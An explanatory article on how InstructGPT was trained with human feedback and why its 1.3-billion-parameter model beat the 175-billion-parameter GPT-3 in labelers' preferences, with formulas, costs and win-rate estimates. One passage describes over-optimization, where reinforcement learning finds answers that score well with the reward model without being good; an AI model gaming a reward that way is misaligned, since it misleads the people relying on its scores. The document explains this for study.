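# InstructGPT's 1.3B model against 175B GPT-3: the result and how it was interpreted

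## GPT-3 and its paid interface before InstructGPT

In January 2022 OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, reported that people it had hired preferred answers from InstructGPT, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI had trained the small model further on example answers and rankings from people. When it announced the result, it also made models of this kind the default for its paying customers.

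OpenAI announced InstructGPT on 27 January 2022 in *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, a web page for a general audience. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave the full account in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They use the name InstructGPT for three models, of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, which all began as GPT-3 models.

### What a base model does

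GPT-3 is a base model, meaning that OpenAI trained it only to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In training, the model receives a stretch of text, often from the web, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model to give the actual next token a higher probability, which researchers call maximizing the log likelihood of the text. To generate text, software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats the process until the passage is long enough.

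The numbers that training adjusts are the model's parameters, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight models of the same design, from 125 million parameters to 175 billion, and "GPT-3" without a number normally means the largest. One of the eight had 1.3 billion parameters. It passed text through 24 layers of computation where the largest model had 96, and it represented each token with 2,048 numbers where the largest used 12,288. The ratio of parameters is about 1 to 135. GPT-2, the model that GPT-3 replaced, had 1.5 billion parameters according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), an annual survey of the field, so the small InstructGPT model was slightly smaller than OpenAI's previous generation. (A chart in OpenAI's announcement labels the small model "1.5B", and some press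 coverage repeated the figure. The announcement's text and the paper both give 1.3 billion.)

Brown and colleagues built GPT-3 to test whether a larger model would be better at picking up a task from its prompt, with no further training, and they found that it was. On most tasks, accuracy rose fairly smoothly with size. The benefit of including worked examples in the prompt often rose with size as well, which they took as a hint that larger models are better at this kind of learning. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* likewise noted that the smaller GPT-2 had mostly lacked this ability. Anyone who had followed this work up to 2021 would have expected a model of 1.3 billion parameters to perform much worse than one of 175 billion.

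### Why GPT-3 needed coaxing

A model that predicts text does not necessarily do what the text asks for. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* illustrates this with the request "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 returned four similar requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. InstructGPT answered in one sentence, saying that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back for everyone to see.

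GPT-3's output is quite reasonable as a prediction, because a line like that on the web could easily come from a list of exercises, where the next line would be another exercise. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, gave roughly this explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions*, saying that GPT-3 continues the prompt as if it were text on "a random webpage". Axios got the example slightly wrong, writing that GPT-3 might go on to explain gravity and relativity, when in OpenAI's sample it doesn't explain anything.

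Ouyang and colleagues printed a second case of the same behaviour. Their prompt (the text a user types in) asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, and the largest GPT-3 model returned three other story requests, also in French. They chose the prompt to illustrate this behaviour but did not select among the outputs. They also warned that samples like these understate GPT-3. When asked a question about a piece of computer code, GPT-3 produced a useless list of multiple-choice options in the printed sample, but it answered the question about half the time, without first being put into what they called a question-answering mode. The examples are therefore good evidence of what GPT-3 did by default but rather weak evidence of what it could do.

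### Prompting and fine-tuning

Users worked around the problem by writing prompts whose most likely continuation was the answer they wanted. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, an early user started every session with a question-and-answer prompt that began with a question about human life expectancy in the United States and its answer. After a prompt in that format, the most likely text to follow a new question is an answer.

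OpenAI's customers used the same trick in many forms, and Ouyang and colleagues list schematic examples of what they submitted to GPT-3. To get baby names, a user would write a heading and a numbered list with two names filled in and the third line blank. To get a simple summary, a user would tell a short story that began "My second grader asked me what this passage means", gave the passage, and ended by saying that the writer had rephrased it in plain terms, followed by a colon. The corresponding prompt for the instruction-following models tells the model to summarize the text for a second-grade student, then gives the text.

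OpenAI's own researchers also had to work to get GPT-3 to follow instructions. Two of them held a contest to find a general-purpose text to place before users' instructions. Each spent an hour with GPT-3 and came up with two candidates, and the winner was the text that got GPT-3 the highest score from a model trained to predict human raters' preferences.

Brown and colleagues gave these ways of setting a task their standard names. In *zero-shot* prompting, the model gets only an instruction in plain language. In *one-shot* prompting, it also gets one worked example, and in *few-shot* prompting it gets as many as fit within GPT-3's 2,048-token limit, typically 10 to 100. The model's parameters don't change in any of the three cases, because the examples only change the text that the model continues.

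GPT-3 usually did better when the prompt included a few examples than when it included none. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. Brown and colleagues thought the zero-shot setting, which gives no examples, was sometimes "unfairly hard" because a bare instruction can leave out what a person would need to know. Their example is a request for a table of world records for the 200-metre dash, which does not specify the table's contents or format.

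*Fine-tuning* changes a model's parameters by training it further, after the first round of next-token prediction, on a smaller set of examples of what it should do. In 2020 this normally meant training on one task at a time, with thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each. Fine-tuning gave strong scores on many benchmarks, but it needed a new dataset for every task, and the resulting model could fail on inputs that differed from its training examples. Brown and colleagues wanted to avoid these problems, so they did not fine-tune GPT-3, though they called fine-tuning a promising direction for later work.

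InstructGPT also used fine-tuning, but with a different aim. Its training data covered a wide mixture of requests so that the model would learn to follow instructions in general, and a plain zero-shot request would be enough.

### OpenAI's paid interface

Customers used GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API) and never received a copy of the model. Their software sent text to OpenAI's computers and got text back. When the service launched on 11 June 2020, OpenAI (2020) described it as a general-purpose "text in, text out" interface that would try to match the pattern of any prompt it received, and told customers they could "program" it by showing it a few examples. OpenAI also mentioned on the launch page, a year and a half before InstructGPT, that customers could improve the service on particular tasks by training it on their own data or on feedback from users or labelers.

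OpenAI gave three main reasons for selling access instead of publishing the model. The income would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations could have run them themselves. And OpenAI could cut off a customer who misused the service, which is impossible once a model is public. It reviewed customers' applications before they went live and refused uses such as spam and harassment.

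Access to the API was free at first. Then, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI reveals the pricing plans for its API*, users had to choose among four plans from 1 October 2020. A free tier provided 100,000 tokens or three months of access, whichever ran out first. One paid plan cost $100 a month for 2 million tokens (5 cents per thousand), plus 8 cents for each additional thousand. Another cost $400 a month for 10 million tokens (4 cents per thousand).

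The first users included the search company Algolia, the study-aid company Quizlet, the discussion site Reddit and some academic researchers. When OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft in September 2020, it called the API its first commercial product and said that tens of thousands of people had applied to use it (OpenAI, 2020). By March 2021, more than 300 applications ran on GPT-3, and the API produced an average of 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021).

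Companies built varied applications on GPT-3. Viable used it to summarize customer feedback from surveys and help-desk tickets, and Fable Studio used it to write dialogue for a character in a virtual-reality story. Algolia built a search product with it. In Algolia's tests on 2.1 million news articles, the product answered complex questions accurately four times as often as BERT, an older language model. These businesses got good results from GPT-3 as it was because they had put effort into their prompts. One developer whom OpenAI quoted said the most successful newcomers were those who understood the "nuances of prompt design", and OpenAI published a library of sample prompts to help others.

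For most of the InstructGPT project, OpenAI picked API customers from a waitlist. Ouyang and colleagues note that the list started with OpenAI employees, which tilted it toward people they knew. OpenAI dropped the waitlist on 18 November 2021 (OpenAI, 2021), about two months before it announced InstructGPT. In the Fortune article *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, Kahn (2022) reported that the API was still the company's only commercial product in January 2022.

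### The 2021 beta

OpenAI's customers could use an instruction-following model before InstructGPT. An earlier version had been in beta, a trial release, since January 2021.

OpenAI wanted to train InstructGPT on the kinds of instructions that real users give, but people rarely gave GPT-3 plain instructions because it did not follow them well. So OpenAI paid contractors to write some. Some contractors wrote any task they could think of, some wrote an instruction with several example questions and answers, and others worked from vague descriptions of what people on the API waitlist had said they wanted to use it for. OpenAI fine-tuned the first model on the contractors' own answers to such prompts and released it to customers.

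Once that model was available, users began writing instructions to it in the Playground, a web page for trying OpenAI's models by hand. Whenever a user switched to an instruction-following model there, OpenAI showed a notice that it might use their prompts to train later versions. Those prompts became the main source of data for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues left out data from customers' finished products because informed consent was easier to get in the Playground.

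One of the beta models was called davinci-instruct-beta-v3. An OpenAI notebook reproduced in *Creating a synthetic Q&A dataset* uses it and describes it as "specialized in following instructions". In November 2021 OpenAI listed the "Instruct Series" among the past year's improvements to the API, along with a content filter and some specialized tools for answering questions. The series was still optional then, and customers who didn't choose it got GPT-3 by default.

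### What "aligned" meant, and three ways to interpret the result

OpenAI presented InstructGPT as progress on alignment, and much of the later disagreement is about that word. Ouyang and colleagues called a model aligned if it acts as its user intends, including unstated intentions such as staying truthful. In practice, they took this to mean being helpful, honest and harmless. They said they could not measure honesty, which would require comparing what a model writes with what it "believes", so they measured whether its statements were true. In the conference version of the paper, they replaced "honest" with "truthful" in the definition of alignment they used for their evaluations.

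By this definition, GPT-3 was misaligned simply because predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Kahn used the word more broadly in Fortune, describing alignment as the problem of making sure an AI system does what humans want, which gets harder as systems become more capable. He wrote that OpenAI cared about alignment because the company meant to build artificial general intelligence, a single system able to do most mental work as well as a person or better.

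People inside and outside OpenAI have interpreted the 1.3-billion-parameter result in three main ways. The alignment interpretation is that the result is evidence that training on human feedback makes models act as people intend. The capability interpretation is that human feedback was a cheap way to get performance that would otherwise have taken a far larger model. The product interpretation is that OpenAI had improved its product, so customers got answers they liked better with less work on their prompts.

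## How the InstructGPT models were trained and what it cost

OpenAI trained the InstructGPT models in three steps. First, contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these examples. The contractors then ranked answers from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, the reward model scored new answers automatically, and OpenAI adjusted the fine-tuned model to get higher scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from numerical rewards for what it tries, without being shown the right answer.

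The method was already in use in 2017, when a group that included Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who both later worked on InstructGPT, used human comparisons to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. OpenAI then applied it to summarizing text. Ouyang and colleagues followed the summarization work closely. Their main change was to widen the range of tasks to nearly anything that customers asked of the API.

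About 40 contractors, called labelers, supplied the feedback. OpenAI found them through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. It screened them first, checking among other things how often their rankings matched its researchers' rankings and how well they answered prompts on sensitive subjects.

Each step had its own set of training prompts:

| Step | Prompts | Labelers' own | Customers' | What labelers added |
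|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example answer to each prompt |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers to each prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

OpenAI removed duplicates and personal information from the customers' prompts and kept no more than about 200 from any one organization. It also divided the data by organization, so that it never trained and tested on prompts from the same customer. About 46% of the prompts were requests for a piece of writing, such as an advertisement or a story. Another 12% were general questions and 11% were requests for ideas. At least 96% of the data was in English.

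### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) works the same way as GPT-3's original training, except that the text to predict is a labeler's answer to a prompt instead of a web page. After this training, the model is more likely to respond to a plain-language request with an answer than with another request.

The 11,295 labeler-written prompts cover fewer than 11,295 separate tasks, because many came from instructions that labelers wrote with several worked examples. From an instruction with six examples, OpenAI could make six training prompts, each with five examples filled in and one left for the model to answer. Half of the answers to the labelers' own prompts were 18 tokens or fewer, and half of those to customers' prompts were 39 or fewer. All the example answers together, including those OpenAI held out for validation, come to about 620,000 tokens, roughly the length of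 five novels.

OpenAI trained the SFT models on this data for 16 passes. After the first pass, the models began to get worse at predicting the held-back answers, which usually means training has gone on too long. OpenAI continued because further passes improved both the labelers' ratings and the reward model's scores. It also used the reward model's scores to choose the final SFT models, so the rankings influenced even these models.

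OpenAI used a lighter version of this step for the models that went on to reinforcement learning, making only two passes through the example answers and mixing in 10% ordinary web text.

### The reward model

Example answers show a model one good response to each prompt, but not which of two decent responses is better. Rankings show this, and they are also quicker to produce because a labeler only has to read the answers.

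The reward model has the same design as GPT-3 except at the last layer. Where GPT-3 gives a probability for every possible next token, the reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and gives a single number. OpenAI trained it to give higher numbers to the answers that labelers ranked higher. While the labelers were working on the training data, their instructions were to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. (OpenAI reversed this order for its final evaluations.)

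For each prompt, a labeler ranked between 4 and 9 answers. Most of the answers came from SFT models, and some came from models that had already been through reinforcement learning. OpenAI split every ranking into pairs. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for 4 answers and 36 for 9. The 33,207 training prompts therefore yielded between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus the ties, which OpenAI dropped.

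The loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible, is

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\; E\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The prompt is *x*, the answer in a pair that the labeler preferred is *y_w*, and the other answer is *y_l*. The reward model's score for an answer is *r*, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The fraction at the front divides by the number of pairs, and E is an average over the data.

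The formula converts the difference between two scores into a predicted probability that a labeler will prefer one answer to the other. If the scores are equal, the prediction is 50% and the loss for that pair is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 1.0 higher, the prediction is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores 3.0 higher, the prediction is 95% and the loss is 0.05. If it scores 1.0 lower, the loss is 1.31, so training corrects confident mistakes much more strongly than it reinforces correct predictions.

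Suppose a labeler ranks four answers in the order A, B, C, D, and the reward model scores them 2, 1, 1 and 0. In four of the six pairs (A–B, A–C, B–D and C–D), the preferred answer scores 1 higher, for a loss of 0.31 each. A scores 2 higher than D, for a loss of 0.13, and B and C tie, for a loss of 0.69. The average loss is 0.35. The B–C pair accounts for a third of the total, and training can reduce its loss by raising B's score relative to C's.

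The reward model's loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. Training therefore does not set a zero point, and OpenAI shifted the scores afterwards so that the labelers' own example answers averaged 0. A positive score means that an answer scored above the average for those human-written examples.

Pairs from the same ranking are not independent, since each answer appears in K − 1 of them. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together and treated them as independent, the reward model overfitted (it learned the training examples instead of the general pattern) within a single pass through the data. OpenAI solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together, which also took much less computation because the model had to read each answer only once.

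To test how well reward models predict the preferences of people whose data they weren't trained on, Ouyang and colleagues divided the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. Given two answers, the models correctly predicted which one a labeler preferred 72.4% of the time for labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of the time for labelers in the group left out. Labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the reward models predicted a labeler's preference nearly as well as another labeler would have, though neither was very reliable.

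OpenAI used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model to train InstructGPT models of all three sizes. A 175-billion-parameter reward model might have predicted the rankings better, but its training was less stable and using it would have been far more expensive. In preliminary experiments, 6B reward models led to equally strong final models. Using the same reward model throughout also made it easier to see the effect of the answering model's size.

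The scores used to train the 1.3B model came from a 6B reward model, almost five times its size. OpenAI didn't need the reward model after training, so the finished 1.3B model took no more compute to run than any other model of its size. But its behaviour partly reflects what the larger model had learned about people's preferences, which matters when interpreting its result against GPT-3.

### Reinforcement learning with PPO

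For the last step, OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm that its researchers had published in 2017. The "policy" is the model being trained. In each round of training, the model answered 512 customer prompts and the reward model scored the answers. PPO then changed the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

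A second 6B model, the value function, estimated what score to expect. It started as a copy of the reward model. PPO made an answer's tokens more probable if the answer scored better than the estimate, and less probable if it scored worse. PPO also limits how much the language model can change in one round. Once a token's probability has changed by more than about 20%, changing it further in the same direction brings no additional benefit.

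OpenAI trained each model this way on 256,000 answers over 500 rounds, with about eight answers per prompt. No person read these answers as part of the training, but labelers had to read between 133,000 and 299,000 answers to produce the rankings for the reward model's training set.

### The PPO-ptx objective

The InstructGPT models that Ouyang and colleagues compared with GPT-3 came from a variant of PPO that they named PPO-ptx, where "ptx" refers to a pretraining mix. It tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

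$$\text{objective}(\phi) = E\left[\,r_\theta(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{RL}_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y \mid x)}\,\right] + \gamma\, E\Big[\log \pi^{RL}_\phi(x)\Big]$$

The first average is over customers' prompts *x* and the model's answers *y*, and the second is over passages of web text. π^RL is the probability that the model in training gives to a piece of text, and π^SFT is the probability it gave at the start of this step, after supervised fine-tuning. φ is the parameters being trained.

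The term *r* is the reward model's score, the only part of the formula based on the rankings. Without it, the penalty would keep the model close to the SFT model and the pretraining term would pull it back toward GPT-3, but nothing would make its answers more like the ones labelers preferred.

The term with β is a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model, and OpenAI set β to 0.02. Suppose each token in a 100-token answer is now 1.65 times as probable as it was under the SFT model. The natural logarithm of 1.65 is about 0.5, so the total over 100 tokens is 50, and multiplying by 0.02 gives a penalty of 1.0. The change is worthwhile only if the new answer scores at least 1.0 higher than one the SFT model would have been just as likely to give. A gap of 1.0 implies a 73% chance that the new answer is preferred.

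OpenAI included the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people like. It learned mostly from answers by SFT models, so its scores may not mean much for very different text. Without the penalty, PPO can find answers that score well without being good, a problem that Ouyang and colleagues call over-optimization. Their experiments support this explanation. Labelers rated the resulting model's answers poorly with β at 0, and also with β at 2, where the penalty is so strong that the model can hardly change. The best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

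The term with γ is ordinary next-token prediction on web text, as in GPT-3's original training. OpenAI set γ to 27.8, but this number doesn't show how important the term is relative to the reward, since the two are in different units. With plain PPO, which lacks this term, the models got worse than GPT-3 at some standard academic tests. On the 1.3B model, setting γ to 20 or more reversed these declines on the tests that OpenAI used for tuning. OpenAI then tried a stronger drift penalty without the pretraining term, but raising β to 100 times its normal value did not reverse the declines and sharply reduced the reward.

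The pretraining term doubled training time, because for every answer in the reinforcement learning step OpenAI also trained on eight passages of web text, about 2 million passages in all. With four passages per answer, the model often got worse at predicting ordinary text as training went on. With 32, early results suggested that labelers would like the answers better, but training took several times as long, so OpenAI chose eight as a compromise. The term made little difference to how much labelers liked the models, so its main benefit was on the academic tests.

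### What the training cost

Ouyang and colleagues reported the computation used for training in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a computer does in a day at a quadrillion (10^15) operations per second. For the 175B model, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and PPO-ptx training took 60, together 1.8% of the 3,640 used in the original training of GPT-3. The researchers described this amount as modest and argued that, at the time, spending on this kind of training was better value than spending on larger models.

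These figures are for the 175B model, and OpenAI did not publish equivalent figures for the 1.3B model. A smaller model needs less compute at every stage of training, in roughly the same proportion, but the reward model and the value function stayed at 6B, so the share for the 1.3B model might have been somewhat different.

The 1.8% also leaves out the compute used to train the reward model and to generate the answers that labelers ranked. Training the reward model can't have added much, since it was a 6B model that went through its data once. The figure covers only the final runs, but OpenAI tried five learning rates (settings for how far each training step moves the parameters) for the 175B SFT model and two for the 175B PPO model. If each attempt used as much compute as the one reported, the total would be about 145 petaflop/s-days, or 4% of GPT-3's original training. OpenAI also ran other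 experiments, such as those on β and γ, though many of these used the 1.3B model and so took little compute.

The figure also excludes the labelers' work, which may have been a large part of the real cost. The conference that published the paper asks authors to state what they paid participants and how much computing they used in total. Ouyang and colleagues answered "No" to both, adding that they had given some information about compute. In an anonymous survey, 17 of the 19 labelers who responded agreed that their pay was fair.

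The figure for GPT-3 has some of the same omissions, since it covers a single training run and none of the experiments that led up to it. The research group Epoch AI found in 2026 that final training runs were a small part of what OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, each spent on computing for research and development. The 1.8% is therefore a fair comparison of one finished run with another, but a poor estimate of what it cost OpenAI to develop the method.

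### How post-training compute grew after 2022

By 2026 the major AI companies spent a much larger share of their computing on this stage of training than OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Researchers now call a model's initial training on next-token prediction "pretraining" and everything done to the model afterwards "post-training".

The change began with reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, o1's reasoning training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. But reasoning compute was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year, so one more tenfold increase would bring them roughly level. That had not happened by June 2025,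 when *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, from the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, described the companies' spending on reinforcement learning as still generally small next to pretraining.

OpenAI's next models relied unusually heavily on post-training. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* (January 2026) says that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use the same base model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months the improvements came from post-training alone. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that GPT-5 took less computing to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had decided that extra post-training was a better use of its resources but could not yet expand post-training to the scale of GPT-4.5's pretraining.

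Some developers now use more compute for post-training than for pretraining. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by a marketing agency, reports secondhand that Cursor, which makes programming software, disclosed using more compute for reinforcement learning on its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pretrain the base model. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell University, showed a SemiAnalysis estimate of a similar shift at OpenAI and Anthropic. It estimates that pretraining falls from 67% of the two companies' combined computing in the first quarter of 2024 to 7% in the last quarter of 2026, while post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters are projections.

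These percentages are not directly comparable with InstructGPT's 1.8%, because they are shares of all the companies' computing, including research and serving customers, while the InstructGPT figure compares two training runs. The ratio of pretraining to post-training is a closer comparison. In early 2024 the companies used about 13 times as much computing power for pretraining as for post-training. By the end of 2026 they are estimated to use about 8 times as much for post-training as for pretraining.

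Much of the growth has also gone into work that InstructGPT's training did not involve. According to Lambert, the standard recipe changed from InstructGPT's three steps to a longer series of stages in 2024, then in 2025 to large-scale reinforcement learning with answers that a computer can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Human preferences are only one of several sources of reward in this kind of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, lists solving science problems and writing code among the things that reinforcement learning teaches the company's models, alongside being helpful, honest and harmless.

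The tasks are also much longer now. InstructGPT wrote a single answer of at most 1,000 tokens to each prompt and got one score for it. In figures from Microsoft that Lambert presented, a typical attempt at a software engineering task during reinforcement learning lasted 93 minutes and took 249 turns.

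## The human comparison of the 1.3B model with GPT-3

OpenAI had contractors rank several finished models' answers to the same customer prompt. The contractors preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT model's answers to those of the 175B GPT-3, even when OpenAI put the winning text from its researchers' prompting contest before each request to help GPT-3 follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues call GPT-3 with this text "few-shot GPT-3" because the text includes worked examples.

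Neither the paper nor OpenAI's announcement gives a percentage for the 1.3B model's result. The commonly quoted 85% is for the 175B InstructGPT model. The size of the 1.3B model's lead has to be estimated, and the estimate depends on how OpenAI set up the comparison.

### The labelers

The team of about 40 contractors who judged the models had also written the example answers and rankings that OpenAI used for training. OpenAI chose them from a larger pool using four criteria. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked model answers, and OpenAI looked for at least 75% agreement with its researchers on each task. They also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored, with a pass mark of about 6 out of 7. Finally, they listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so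 it used these lists to build a team that covered many groups. The final choice was partly subjective.

Nineteen labelers answered an anonymous demographic survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and no other nationality had more than one respondent. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a bachelor's or master's degree. Ouyang and colleagues write that the group clearly does not represent everyone who will use the models or be affected by them.

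### The test prompts

The test set had 3,196 prompts, all from customers whose prompts OpenAI had not used in training. Each customer contributed 1.8 prompts on average, so the set covers roughly 1,800 customers. Half the prompts had 49 tokens or fewer, but a minority with long documents pasted in raised the average to 115.

The published breakdown of tasks describes the reward model's prompts, which came from the same source. Most were writing, general questions or requests for ideas, and 8.4% were chat. Rewriting, summarization, classification, extracting information and answering questions about a supplied text each accounted for less than 7%. Most of these tasks have no answer key. Two good advertisements for the same product, for example, may have hardly a sentence in common. OpenAI therefore relied mainly on people's preferences.

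### Ratings and rankings

A labeler first judged each answer by itself, rating its overall quality from 1 to 7 and answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether it attempted the right task, kept to explicit limits like a number of paragraphs, contained made-up facts, or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. The labeler then ranked all the answers to the prompt from best to worst. OpenAI encouraged ties between answers of similar quality. To save money, it had only one labeler judge most comparisons.

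The ratings from 1 to 7 gave much the same order of models as the rankings. The yes-or-no questions give some idea of why labelers preferred InstructGPT. On tasks where everything in the answer should come from the supplied text, such as summarization, InstructGPT models made something up 21% of the time and GPT-3 models 41%. InstructGPT models also kept to explicit limits more often and were less likely to miss the task altogether. OpenAI reported that sexual or violent content was equally rare for both.

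These results give little information about the 1.3B model in particular, because the headline figures combine all three model sizes. There were too few answers of each kind to compare the models individually.

### Win rates and the 85% figure

Ouyang and colleagues presented the main result as a chart of each model's win rate against the 175B SFT model, which OpenAI had trained only on example answers. The researchers chose this opponent because its performance was near the middle of the group. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which labelers preferred a model's answer to the SFT model's, so a model exactly as good as the SFT model would have a win rate of 50%.

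The chart shows GPT-3, few-shot GPT-3, SFT, PPO and PPO-ptx models at 1.3B, 6B and 175B parameters. Each point shows how often labelers preferred a model's outputs to those of the 175B SFT model. The famous result is that the 1.3B PPO-ptx model scores higher than the 175B GPT-3, which is an indirect comparison because both were scored against the SFT model.

Ouyang and colleagues also found that labelers preferred the 175B InstructGPT's answers to the 175B GPT-3's 85 ± 3% of the time, and to few-shot 175B GPT-3's 71 ± 4% of the time (these and the paper's other margins are 95% confidence intervals). All these models have 175 billion parameters, so the 85% measures the effect of training at a fixed size.

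Later accounts often mistakenly attribute the 85% figure to the 1.3B model. The blog post *How InstructGPT is trained* (2025), for example, states that evaluators preferred the 1.3B model to the 175B GPT-3 85% of the time. The mistake is easy to make because the paper's introduction gives the 1.3B model's result three sentences before the 85% figure.

### Estimating the 1.3B model's lead

The Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for paired comparisons, converts results against a common opponent into a prediction for a direct match. It gives each competitor A a strength *s_A* and assumes that

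$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

The reward model's loss uses the same formula, with the score *r* as the logarithm of the strength. If A beats the common opponent with probability *p_A*, its odds are *p_A*/(1 − *p_A*), and likewise for B. The odds that A beats B are then

$$\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{1 - P(A \text{ beats } B)} = \frac{p_A/(1-p_A)}{p_B/(1-p_B)}$$

If one model beats the SFT model 50% of the time and another beats it 20% of the time, their odds against it are 1 and 0.25. The first model's odds against the second are 1 divided by 0.25, or 4 to 1, which is a win rate of 80%.

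The paper has enough data to check the method of comparing models indirectly through the SFT model. OpenAI fine-tuned one version of the 175B GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, two public collections of academic language tasks, and compared each with the 175B InstructGPT both directly and through the SFT model. InstructGPT won 73.4% of its comparisons with the SFT model, which is odds of 2.76.

| Opponent of the 175B InstructGPT | Opponent's win rate against SFT | InstructGPT's predicted win rate | InstructGPT's measured win rate |
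|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN | 29.8% | 87% | 78 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 trained on T0 | 26.8% | 88% | 79 ± 4% |

Both predictions are in the right direction but about 9 points too high, which is more than the margins of error can explain. In log-odds, the measured gap is about two-thirds of the predicted gap in both cases. One likely reason is that labelers' choices are partly arbitrary, which pulls lopsided results toward 50%.

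Working backward from InstructGPT's 85% win rate against the 175B GPT-3 also overestimates GPT-3. It gives GPT-3 a 33% win rate against the SFT model, but labelers rated GPT-3 below FLAN and T0, which won only 30% and 27%. Correcting for the exaggeration gives about 17%. For few-shot GPT-3, the correction lowers the estimate from 53% to 42%, which agrees with the paper's ranking of it below the SFT model.

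The 1.3B model did better than few-shot GPT-3, so its win rate against the SFT model was probably above 40%, compared with about 17% for the 175B GPT-3.

The 1.3B model's direct win rate against GPT-3 can also be estimated without the SFT model. The 175B InstructGPT's odds of winning were 5.7 against plain GPT-3 and 2.4 against few-shot GPT-3. Dividing the first by the second gives few-shot GPT-3 odds of about 2.3 against plain GPT-3, or a win rate of 70%. The 1.3B model was better than few-shot GPT-3, so it should beat plain GPT-3 at least 70% of the time. If it was no better than the 175B InstructGPT, its win rate is at most 85%.

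The win rate of 70% to 85% is a rough estimate, and given the margins of error on the two measured rates, its lower limit could be anywhere from 60% to 78%. The 1.3B model's lead over GPT-3 was still probably substantial, but smaller than the 85% figure alone suggests.

### What each stage of training added

Labelers least preferred the answers GPT-3 gave without a few-shot prompt. Adding the prompt helped, fine-tuning on example answers helped more, and reinforcement learning with either PPO or PPO-ptx helped most.

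The few-shot text reduced the 175B InstructGPT's win rate over GPT-3 from 85% to 71%, which closes about half of the gap in log odds. Because OpenAI got this improvement without changing the model, it supports the view that GPT-3 already had much of the ability that labelers were rewarding and needed help to show it. OpenAI similarly described its training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts.

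The other half of the gap remained, however. Reinforcement learning improved a good deal on training with example answers alone, since labelers preferred the 175B InstructGPT to the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model of the same size 73.4% of the time.

### Prompts from users of earlier instruction models

Most of the test prompts came from customers using an earlier instruction-following model in the Playground. These customers tended to write plain requests, which suit GPT-3 poorly, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage.

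To check whether the original prompts had favored InstructGPT, OpenAI repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had submitted to GPT-3, many of them in formats that suit a base model. The results did not change significantly, though the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse than on the original prompts. OpenAI left few-shot GPT-3 out of this test because the customers' prompts were already in a form meant for GPT-3.

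The comparison on prompts written for GPT-3 is the most important check in the study. If InstructGPT had won only because GPT-3 received the wrong kind of prompt, InstructGPT's lead should have mostly disappeared on these prompts.

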